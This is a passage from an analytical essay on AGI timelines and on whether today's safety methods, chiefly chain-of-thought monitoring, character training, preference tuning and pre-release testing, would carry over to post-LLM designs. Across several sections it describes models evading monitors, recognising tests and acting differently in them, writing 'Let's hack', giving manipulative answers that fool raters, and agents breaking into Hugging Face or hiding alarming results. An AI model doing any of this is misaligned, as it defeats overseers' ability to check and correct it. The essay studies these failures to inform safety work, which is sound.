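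The length of this delay matters about as much as the choice of row. If a transformer-sized advance could become AGI immediately, the chance of reaching AGI this way by 2032 would be 40%. If development takes two years, the discovery has to come by 2030, and the chance falls to 31%. If it takes five years, the discovery has to come by 2027, and the chance is 10%.

These numbers make it hard to defend being nearly certain that AGI will not arrive by 2032. Someone who puts the chance below 1% but accepts a 27% chance of an advance as big as deep learning by then must believe that such an advance would have less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2032. They must also believe that LLMs have almost no chance of leading to AGI on their own by then. Someone could hold both beliefs, but the claim that AGI needs a new paradigm is not enough to justify either.

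The answer for the funder in the earlier examples depends on what she means by a long wait. If she means more than fifteen years, Lindy's law gives a 38% chance (9/24) for a transformer-sized advance and 52% (16/31) for one the size of deep learning. She had guessed 50%. Combined with her other estimates, updated on the evidence from 2026, these figures put the chance that all four claims in the popular argument are true between 11% and 16%. If she means only "after 2032", that chance is higher, but then the long wait hardly justifies ignoring the problem. Byrnes argues that even AGI in 25 years, the late end of his range, would call for urgent work now, because people routinely plan that far ahead for retirement and infrastructure.

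### What an early date says about the design

When AGI arrives is also evidence about its design. If it arrives early, it will probably be an LLM, because LLMs have a head start.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI will come from LLMs and 40% that it will come from a new paradigm. She thinks the chance of arrival by 2032 is 50% in the first case and 15% in the second. Out of 100 possible futures, AGI comes from LLMs in 60, and it arrives by 2032 in 30 of those. It comes from a new paradigm in the other 40, and it arrives by 2032 in 6 of those. So if AGI arrives by 2032, the chance that it came from LLMs is 30 out of 36, or 83%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the chance that it will come from LLMs is 30 out of 64, or 47%.

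She would get the 15% by taking the 31% chance of a transformer-sized advance with two years of development and halving it, because the advance might not be enough. If she thinks development would be faster and one advance would probably be enough, she might say 35% instead. AGI would then arrive by 2032 in 14 of the 40 new-paradigm futures, and the chance that an early AGI is an LLM would fall to 30 out of 44, or 68%.

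| Chance of arrival by 2032 under a new paradigm | Chance that AGI is an LLM if it arrives by 2032 | Chance that AGI is an LLM if it arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 83% | 47% |
| 35% | 68% | 54% |

The effect matters even to someone who mostly agrees with the skeptics. After the evidence from 2026, the funder gives LLMs only a 33% chance of becoming AGI. If she puts the chance of arrival by 2032 at 50% for an AGI that is an LLM and 15% for one that isn't, then an AGI that arrives by 2032 has a 62% chance of being an LLM. If she raises the 15% to 35%, that chance falls to 41%. So a grant meant to help before 2032 has a different target from one meant to help in the 2040s, and she has to decide which years she is trying to affect before choosing between LLM work and other work.

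She could misuse this calculation by treating a change in her own forecast as an observation. Suppose good results from LLMs lead her to expect AGI sooner. She may raise her estimate for LLMs because of those results, but she shouldn't raise it again because her date has moved closer, since she hasn't observed AGI arriving early.

### Could LLMs find their own successor?

LLMs might help invent their replacement, though the calculation treats the two designs as rivals. Alexander expects AI research to speed up further once AI systems contribute to it. If he is right, the chance of an early new paradigm depends partly on how good LLMs become, and a successor is likely to come soonest if LLMs almost reach AGI.

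Byrnes has two replies. First, he doesn't expect LLMs to make the discovery. He thinks they will help, but not in a fundamentally different way from how search engines and PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, have helped.

Tools can still shorten the wait considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher looking for a new paradigm spends 60% of her time writing code and running experiments, and 40% deciding what to try and what the results mean. If LLMs make the first part ten times as fast, a project that used to take 100 days takes 46. At that rate, a nine-year search would take about four years. Even if the first part took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so a much larger speedup would require LLMs to do some of the deciding too.

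The study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that in mid-2026 LLMs could not yet do that part well. Mathematics offers a more encouraging example. In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame. If the proof announced in November 2026 is correct, an LLM has helped end the kind of wait he described. But mathematicians had known exactly what they needed to prove since 1859. Nobody can yet state the missing idea in AI as precisely, so an LLM would also have to work out what to look for.

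Byrnes also replies that he isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery. He is less worried about the period before the new paradigm, which most alignment researchers are already working on, than about what comes after. But the two periods overlap if LLM agents do most of the research. The developers would then rely on those agents to run the experiments and report what the new system does. If an agent hid or misread an alarming result, the developers could have less warning than they thought.

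## How much warning there would be, and what regulation could see

A new paradigm could take twenty years to arrive and still go from obscure to dangerous in the last few months of that period. Steven Byrnes expects roughly this of brain-like AGI. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a small group building a superintelligence with little money and almost no warning, in a world much like today's. If he is right, laws aimed at huge training runs may not cover such a project at all.

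### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

Byrnes regards the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a single learning algorithm that is repeated in about 100 million similar units and begins life knowing almost nothing. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and it changed rather little after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet that design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning method can produce general intelligence, and that nobody has found it yet.

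Byrnes also thinks the method would not give quick results. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system wouldn't learn that way, just as a person who hears something baffling says "huh?" instead of repeating it. It would have to work its way up to human understanding unaided, so for years it would do nothing that LLMs couldn't do better. But by the time it could use language and do useful intellectual work, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took little more.

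He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. Fifteen researchers would do 30 person-years of work in two years, and a hundred would do it in less than four months. He estimates the calendar time at two years or less, and doesn't rule out a single training run reaching both milestones in the same week. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs keep improving, allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

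Byrnes expects training to be very cheap. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that 10^14 arithmetic operations per second would be more than enough to match a brain. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs 8.3 × 10^13. One commenter objected that only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment and that graphics chips run such networks very differently, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

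Byrnes thinks that one such card could be enough even for training, and that the new systems will need a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. His benchmark is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. These guesses don't quite fit together, since the card would need more than seven years to do that many operations. But he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres. At about 10^15 operations per second each, ten of them could finish in a little over three weeks.

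The public might see nothing during this time. A group with such low costs doesn't need to sell a product, and its engineers would rather improve the system than prepare it for customers. Byrnes thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive before anyone has released an earlier version.

### What his critics deny

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden jumps that could have happened years earlier, though he offers Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat as exceptions. The objection counts against a simple undiscovered method. The brain is good evidence that *some* undiscovered method exists, but much weaker evidence that the method is simple.

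Another reader of the post agreed that the brain's method would fit in the genome but said that twenty separate innovations would fit too. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps, so each innovation was probably useful by itself. Researchers might then find a few of them, build something impressive, and spend many years on the rest. This is an argument against the claim that little work remains after the first impressive results. Someone replied that if you copy a modern steam engine one piece at a time, it may not run until you add the last piece. That is a fair answer for a team copying the brain, but a weaker one for someone like LeCun, who is designing his own system and can test each part as he goes.

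Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply. He argues that a new method could still use imitation. Engineers could also train it on human writing, or attach an early version to an LLM, and either would produce useful systems sooner and make progress more gradual. Byrnes answered that a reflex to repeat what other people say would hinder a learner. Greenblatt's position seems stronger, because engineers need to find only some use for the data, and the ARC contestants readily combined methods when that raised their scores.

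Greenblatt also argues that the first dangerous version would need a lot of computation. He expects someone with a large cluster of chips to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Early versions might need 1,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, and bringing that down to the human level would take time. He points out that LLMs took years to develop even though the ideas behind them would fit in a 30-page guide.

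In a July 2026 note, Byrnes responded that people exaggerate how much LLMs have gained from a long series of efficiency improvements. He thinks whatever gains there were came about for reasons specific to LLMs, particularly their dependence on data and computing power.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also read the history of Go differently. Greenblatt estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. Earlier Go programs had also spent years within the human range. Byrnes compares those programs to LLMs, and AlphaZero to the new paradigm. Greenblatt replies that in this analogy LLMs would automate a good deal of human work first, so the new system wouldn't arrive in a world like today's.

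He gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gave roughly a 10% chance to a broader scenario, in which AI suddenly advances by at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research.

Another commenter under the post replies to a reader who saw no reason to expect a new paradigm within ten years if LLMs stall. The reply doesn't dispute Byrnes's premises. It estimates the computation of a human lifetime at about 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, so researchers can already afford experiments on this scale. But being able to afford the experiments doesn't mean anyone knows which ones to run, and the commenter wouldn't put the chance of AGI within ten years above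 about 25% on these grounds alone.

### What a compute threshold would catch

Lawmakers have mostly used the size of a training run to decide which AI models deserve attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The table compares these thresholds with four training runs, with costs based on the price of $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 operations.

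| Training run | Operations | Cost | EU line (10^25) | State line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess, a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 | $13,000 | 500 times below | 5,000 times below |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | $200,000 | 33 times below | 333 times below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | $13 million | 2 times above | 5 times below |
| Greenblatt's inefficient early version, 1,000 lifetimes | 3 × 10^26 | $200 million | 30 times above | 3 times above |

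The choice of 2022 model makes little difference. For a model that used 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a thousandth of that compute would be 1/4,000 of the EU line instead of 1/500.

Whether the thresholds work therefore depends on how inefficient the first version is. If it needs more than about 33 human lifetimes of computation, it exceeds the EU threshold, and above 333 it exceeds the state threshold too. But a law that covers the first version may not cover later ones. If the early version in the last row became ten times more efficient every year, an equally capable system would fall below the state threshold after about six months and below the EU threshold after a year and a half.

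The EU's *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Lowering the threshold to 10^22 would cover Byrnes's system, but a run of that size costs less than $7,000 at the price used here. The rule would then also cover many harmless university projects, and regulators would have to find the dangerous one among them.

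Large training runs also give regulators advance notice. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to cross the threshold, which can happen while it is still planning the training. If the arrival is gradual, regulators could hear about a system before it exists.

Monitoring data centres has the same strengths and weaknesses. It would reveal the cluster in Greenblatt's scenario. Byrnes thinks it would help only a little in his, because tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the system once they knew how. Monitoring could matter more after training. Byrnes estimates that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run a million copies, while a laboratory with ten H100s could run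 a hundred copies. A government that controlled the big sites might limit how many copies ran there, if it acted before the system broke into them.

### Thresholds in dollars

Several American proposals also use dollar thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At the table's price, Greenblatt's early version would meet the training-cost threshold, but no new product could meet the revenue threshold in its first year on the market.

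Anthropic's policy framework, the basis for its draft federal bill, covers developers of very large models if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). AMI Labs has no known product, so it could qualify only by spending in a single year nearly all the money it raised in March 2026.

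These limits sensibly spare small companies the cost of audits and reports. But they are based on the assumption that a dangerous developer will be rich, which has been true of LLM developers but might not be true of those who build the successor to LLMs.

### Rules that depend on what a system can do

Exceeding the EU's computation threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is also classed as posing systemic risk if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Neither route depends on the amount of computation, so the Commission could use them on a system trained for $13,000 if it knew the system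 existed.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, is a bigger obstacle. It excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive at that stage.

A system of LeCun's design could fall outside the Commission's guidelines. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025). A planner that outputs robot movements doesn't meet the second condition, however much computation it used. It could still qualify under the Act itself, where the test is whether a model is competent at a wide range of tasks, but someone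 would have to argue that it is.

Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Some of the bills before Congress, however, concern what AI systems can do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. All three could sensibly be applied to a JEPA planner or a brain-like system, but they may be too broad, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July arguably met the second one.

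The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power could apply to any model design, but only to companies that the law counts as frontier developers.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of three AI bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let regulators limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, the only measure here aimed directly at a sudden jump. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and in Byrnes's scenario the whole climb to superintelligence might take less time than that.

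### Company tests

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, in which they promise stricter precautions once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. According to Tam's *United States*, California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. Because a model's abilities trigger the precautions, a framework could apply to any design its company builds, but three things could still go wrong.

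- **The tests come too late.** If a company tests a model only before release, it learns nothing about a system it never plans to release. In November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. This would help with a new paradigm even more than with LLMs.
- **The tests come too seldom.** Suppose a company tests every six months, and a system takes three months to go from harmless to dangerous. The chance that no test falls within those three months is 50%. If the climb takes two years, the company will test the system about four times on the way up.
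- **The result goes out of date.** A brain-like system would keep learning after the test. Byrnes points out that it might not understand something on the day of the test and then work it out later. A test of an LLM with fixed weights doesn't have this problem to the same degree.

A group of ten people in a university department probably has no framework. The easiest remedy would be for universities and funders of unconventional AI research to require one as a condition of support, with tests at set intervals during development.

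### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting rules depend on what happened, so in principle they apply to systems of any design. But the details of a law can exclude a new paradigm. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but it covers only systems offered to outsiders and leaves out incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered that breach, even though it was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed it.

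Incident reporting also works only if small accidents come before large ones. They probably would if the new paradigm arrived gradually, and regulators could learn from them. If Byrnes is right, the first serious incident could involve a system that is already too capable to stop.

Whistleblowers can also report a danger regardless of how much computing power a system uses. Connecticut's law focuses on protecting them and on internal channels for reporting risks. But a whistleblower has to recognize the danger, and in Byrnes's scenario the system looks like an academic curiosity until shortly before the end. The whole team may also believe that its work makes AI safer. Byrnes complains that researchers who want to replace LLMs often describe their designs as "controllable" or "robust", and that campaigners against LLMs can mistake these researchers for allies; legislators could make the same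 mistake.

### How much warning to plan for

A funder has to decide whether safety work on a new paradigm can wait until the paradigm shows results. If the work takes three years and Byrnes is right, work that waits for those results will finish too late. Greenblatt expects the fast phase to last from about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, though he says the length depends on when one starts counting.

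Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives Byrnes's account a 20% chance of being right. Suppose she also thinks that if it is wrong, there is a 50% chance that less than three years will separate the first impressive results from a dangerous system. Her chance of finishing too late if she waits is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If she gave Byrnes's account no weight, the chance would still be 50%.

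She should expect more warning if the first impressive system without an LLM at its core costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, or if companies attach new learning methods to LLMs and get steady, modest gains. She should expect less if a small laboratory trains a system from scratch on a few chips and it learns language or a skilled trade without many human examples. She would learn more from either observation than from another record score by an LLM. A plan should begin before a company launches the new system as a product, because the warning period may be over by then.

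## Safety methods that depend on features of language models

A funder who starts before the new paradigm shows results has no new system to study, so she can only ask which of today's safety methods would still work on a different kind of system. Several of them depend on convenient features of LLMs, such as reasoning in English, that another design might lack.

### A test for transfer

Transfer is the degree to which a safety method or finding obtained on LLMs still holds for a system of another design. She can estimate it for each method separately:

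1. List what the method assumes about the system.
2. Check whether the candidate design has each of those features.
3. If one is missing, ask whether engineers could add it, and whether they would keep it if it made the product slower or dearer.
4. Decide in advance what observation would show that the method has stopped working.

The table applies the second step to five assumptions. Its entries are based on supporters' descriptions of the designs, and a company that built one of these designs might change it.

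| Assumption | JEPA planner | Neurosymbolic hybrid | Program search | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reasons in readable text | No, it compares lists of numbers | Partly: people can read its rules and records | Partly: people can read the program it finds | No, though it might talk to itself |
| Its training began with imitating people | No | Only in an LLM part | Only if an LLM guides the search | No |
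| People instruct it in natural language | No, V-JEPA 2 took pictures of the goal | Usually | No, it takes examples | Once it has learned language |
| Its weights stay fixed after training | Yes in V-JEPA 2, but the full design could keep training its critic | Yes, but its stored facts change | Often, but its library may grow | No |
| It learned by gradient descent | Yes | The network did, the rules didn't | Only the network that guides the search | Unknown |

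A method that needs two features fails if either is missing, and most interpretability work needs little beyond the feature in the last row, so counting the yeses in a column would be a mistake.

### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor, usually another LLM, can read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that models about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does.

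The method works partly because of how a transformer computes. Information moves up through the layers, and a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token. A network with 100 layers can therefore do at most about 100 sequential steps before it writes a token. A problem that takes 3,000 sequential steps needs 30 passes, with at least 29 tokens written in between. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. They add that people can understand this reasoning only because pretrained models tend to use words as people do, and that the text may still omit the part that would reveal misbehavior.

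A JEPA planner has neither feature. It can run its world model forward for as many steps as its designers allow without producing any text.

LLMs could also lose both. The 2025 paper lists four causes: heavier reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers no matter how strange the reasoning looks; training that grades the reasoning itself; indirect pressure from grading the final answers; and new architectures. An example of a new architecture appeared in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reported that part of GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, in which the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times before the network writes the next token. If 40 of the 100 layers ran six times instead of once, the network could do 300 steps between tokens, and the 3,000-step problem would need only 9 written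 tokens.

Looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so competitors have good reason to copy them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that the company cares deeply about monitoring. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. But he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

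OpenAI's results support his view on that. In March the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Six months later, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke fewer safety rules overall. Even so, OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that the problem would grow as models become more intelligent.

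Pretraining is one cause of reduced chain-of-thought monitorability. Developers track its progress with log-perplexity, the average penalty for a model's next-token predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began answering long-standing mathematical questions. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), forum user draganover collects evidence that lower log-perplexity reliably lets a model do more work without writing its reasoning down. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on a minimum log-perplexity and not go below it until they can monitor models well enough, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

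The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer. For example, reasoning supplies one bit of information if it settles a question for a reader who, having seen only the question, thought yes and no equally likely. The training improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The method requires a written chain of thought, so it would not work on a JEPA planner.

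*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that would show a loss of monitorability: legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). If coverage falls while the model's accuracy holds up, the model is doing more of its reasoning outside the text. A company can also test for a loss by planting known sabotage in, for example, 200 test runs. If a monitor catches 120 cases from the actions alone and 180 when it also sees the reasoning, the reasoning helps it catch 60 more. If the figures for the next model are 120 and 125, the reasoning barely helps.

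### Written principles and character training

Companies also write down how they want a model to behave. In one common method, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers based on these written principles, and further training makes the rewritten versions more likely. Character training uses a similar method to encourage traits such as honesty or curiosity.

These methods assume that a model communicates in natural language and was first trained to imitate human text. By the time developers train it to be honest, its training data has already included millions of sentences that use the word, along with stories about honest people and liars, so they only have to pick out a pattern that is already there. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* considers this lucky because LLMs learn to speak, and learn what people value, long before they could take over, which lets developers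 point them at a goal instead of defining it.

A written rule about honesty has no effect on a JEPA planner until someone translates it into a cost function. Brain-like AGI would eventually understand the rule, but understanding a rule isn't enough to make a system want to follow it.

One sign of failure is therefore that a system knows its rules but does not follow them. For example, a system might answer 98% of questions about its rules correctly but break them in 30% of trials, the same rate as before it read them. Reading the rules taught it what its trainers want but did not change its behavior. The trials should include situations that neither the rules nor the training examples mention, because any learner can memorize the listed cases.

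### Tuning on human preferences

In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores 2 points more than its rival should win 88% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then raises the model's average score, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to the pretrained model. Carried to completion, this makes the probability of each answer proportional to

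(probability in the pretrained model) × e^(r/β)

The first factor is the contribution of imitation, and it can matter more than the ratings. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an honest one that scores 1 and a manipulative one that fools the raters and scores 3. People rarely write manipulative answers of this kind, so suppose also that the pretrained model gives that answer a probability of 0.1%. With β at 1, tuning raises this to only 0.7%. A learner that had never imitated anyone might start with the two answers equally likely, and the same tuning would make it give the manipulative one 88% of the time.

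Steven Byrnes similarly argues that LLMs behave as well as they do mainly because they imitate people. He thinks a brain-like learner would lack this protection and would use its knowledge of people to get whatever its reward function favours. LLMs can lose this protection too. If β falls to 0.2, the model gives the manipulative answer 96% of the time, even though it started by imitating people. So an LLM that has gone through a lot of reinforcement learning may already partly resemble the systems that worry Byrnes.

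Raters also have to be able to judge what they see. They can read a paragraph, but ten seconds of a robot's movements may reveal little about the damage it will do in a kitchen. A sign of this problem would be ratings that improve while results don't. If raters prefer the new version of a household robot in 70% of clips, but owners report as many broken plates as before, the tuning has only made the robot look more careful.

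### Testing a model before release

Developers test a finished model and then release the same weights to everyone, so one set of tests covers every copy. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it, and that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Still, OpenAI found that models with better scores tended to behave better in real use. That finding is about LLMs, so developers of a new design would have to establish it again, which they can't do until the system is in use.

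A brain-like AGI would keep learning after testing, so 100,000 copies would gradually become slightly different from one another. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a dangerous habit in a given month, about ten would develop one each month, and a test on the day of release could not detect these habits. LLM agents that keep notes have a mild form of this problem, and testers can deal with much of it by testing the model together with its notes.

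Repeating the tests on copies already in use would reveal the loss. If a copy fails 2% of 1,000 hidden cases at release and 5% three months later, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Copies that started out identical and now fail on different cases are another sign.

### Whether present systems are evidence at all

Some researchers think the problem extends beyond particular methods. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that the classic fears about AI concern systems that, like people, model the world, consider what their actions would do, and can plot in private to get what they want. He accepts the studies showing that LLMs don't do this, but says they show that LLMs aren't AGI, not that AGI would be safe.

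He thought developers could make LLMs a thousand times bigger without any danger that they would end the world, and that for the same reason LLMs would never make great scientific discoveries. Developers couldn't remove the limit on ability without also removing the limit on danger. He worried most that nobody would notice this happening. A researcher who was satisfied that LLMs are safe might make a small change to the architecture, still think of the result as an LLM, and overlook that the change had removed the reason for believing it was safe.

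Later events have counted against Ruthenis's reassurance about LLMs. In July 2026 OpenAI's LLM agents broke into another company, and LLMs now produce new mathematics. Ruthenis explained at the time that he meant LLMs as developers then trained them, with no clever software or modifications, so his claim might not cover reasoning models. But on that reading it applies to almost nothing anyone now sells. His warning about small changes has held up much better. Korbak and colleagues based part of their case for monitoring on the way information flows through a transformer, and a change as small as looping a block of layers weakens that part of the case.

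A reviewer of the essay accepted that facts about one kind of AI needn't hold for another, but thought "nearly no data" went too far. A network that predicts what people will write has to predict their decisions, so it could well acquire goals and plans. Fairly simple learning methods also do well at many different tasks, which suggests that today's systems have captured at least some of what makes the brain intelligent. The reviewer still took little comfort from how well LLMs behave, because the theories that predict disaster later also predict roughly this behaviour now. If the pessimists' theory gave this behaviour a 90% chance and the optimists' theory gave it 95%, observing it should shift the odds between them by only about 6%.

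John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues from the history of research fields that a new paradigm arises when someone solves a field's big central problem, and that solving the old paradigm's small problems rarely helps with the new one. He is certain that at least one paradigm change will come before superintelligence. He also warns against leaving the difficulty of such a change to AI assistants, because their alignment research might look good to the people checking it and then fail on the next design.

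One critic answered that many fields advance through small improvements that combine easily. Better data, better optimizers and better chips all help a language model more or less independently, the critic said, and a new architecture usually keeps most of the old parts. Wentworth replied that deep learning can work this way because researchers have already solved its central problem. A mechanical engineer in the same discussion gave him some support, saying that the hard part of designing a new kind of surgical robot is finding out what it has to do, and that even the best design fails if engineers get that wrong.

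Alignment looks more like the surgical robot, since nobody can yet specify what would make a superintelligence safe. This supports Wentworth's view of superintelligence, but a funder may care first about the earliest dangerous systems, and those might arrive before the paradigm change he expects. The critic thought AI might take over the research before any new paradigm was needed.

Defenders of present work also point to the last row of the table. A JEPA planner is a large network trained by gradient descent, and so is the guide in most program searches. The worst surprises are likely to come from these opaque learned parts rather than from code that people wrote and can read, so knowledge of how gradient descent shapes a network should stay useful. This reply is good for LeCun's design but weaker for Byrnes's, because nobody knows how closely the brain's learning resembles gradient descent.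 It also doesn't apply to methods that depend on the features in the first four rows.

### Hybrids that contain an LLM

LLMs may well be part of whatever comes next. The leading entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest used an LLM to write programs, and companies are adding memory and planning to LLMs instead of starting over. A hybrid system containing an LLM would have some of the features these safety methods depend on, but only for the work that the LLM does.

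| The LLM's job | What it restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a user's request for a planner | Instructions in natural language | How the planner chooses its actions |
| Suggesting plans or programs for another part to test | Candidates that resemble human work | How the other part picks among them |
| Directing the other parts | Readable reasoning, an imitative start and natural language, for the main decisions | What the other parts do between instructions |

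The second row offers less protection than it seems to. If each suggestion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a system that draws 1,000 suggestions has a 63% chance of drawing at least one harmful one. If that suggestion gets the best score, the search will choose it, however rare it was in the LLM's output.

Even when an LLM directs a robot, the LLM's reasoning may cover only a little of what the robot does. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose a movement, so a robot using a similar planner would choose 225 movements an hour. If the LLM gave the robot one instruction an hour, a monitor could read the reasoning behind that instruction but would have no reasoning to read for the 225 movements.

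The reverse arrangement, in which an unaligned model directs aligned parts, is worse. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* points out that the resulting system can be unaligned, much as a dishonest manager can divide a fraud into tasks that each look innocent to the clerk who does it. Ruthenis gave another reason why a system might not behave as well as its parts. If developers trained an LLM never to mention murder, an agent built from it would still have to think about deaths to avoid causing them, so it would probably find a substitute for the word. His example is evidence against relying on forbidden topics for safety, but much weaker evidence against monitoring, since a monitor might still work out from the context what the substitute meant.

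Engineers can measure how much a hybrid depends on its LLM by replacing the LLM with a much weaker one. If the hybrid's success rate falls from 80% to 20%, most of its ability depends on a part that safety researchers know how to study. If the rate falls only to 75%, the LLM is mostly an interface, and the hybrid belongs with the designs that have no LLM.

Hybrids raise the value of chain-of-thought research for the funder, who now gives LLMs a 33% chance of becoming AGI. If she thinks 60% of the alternatives would contain an LLM, and that the LLM would control the system in half of those, the research would apply to another 0.67 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 20% of futures, or 53% in all. She should then reduce that total for the chance that LLMs stop reasoning in readable text, which would leave 32% if she puts that chance at 40%.

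## Safety methods that carry over to other designs

Many safety methods require much less of a system than readable reasoning. The Alignment Forum post that ranked other designs by their similarity to LLMs suggests several methods that might work on an AI that is at least as capable as today's LLMs but not far more capable than people.

Researchers have trained LLMs to describe in English what an LLM's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) represent. The same method might work on other networks, if networks that learn about the same world come to represent it in similar ways. Developers could also compare a model before and after a stage of training. If a component that responds to signs of a test is active on 1% of inputs before the training and 20% after, they know what to investigate. Honesty training might carry over too. In one version, a model finishes a task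 and then reports whether it broke any rules, and the developer rewards accurate reports.

The author gave reasons to expect all this but reported no experiments on systems without an LLM. Honesty training looks the least likely to transfer, because a system must be able to answer questions before anyone can reward it for answering truthfully.

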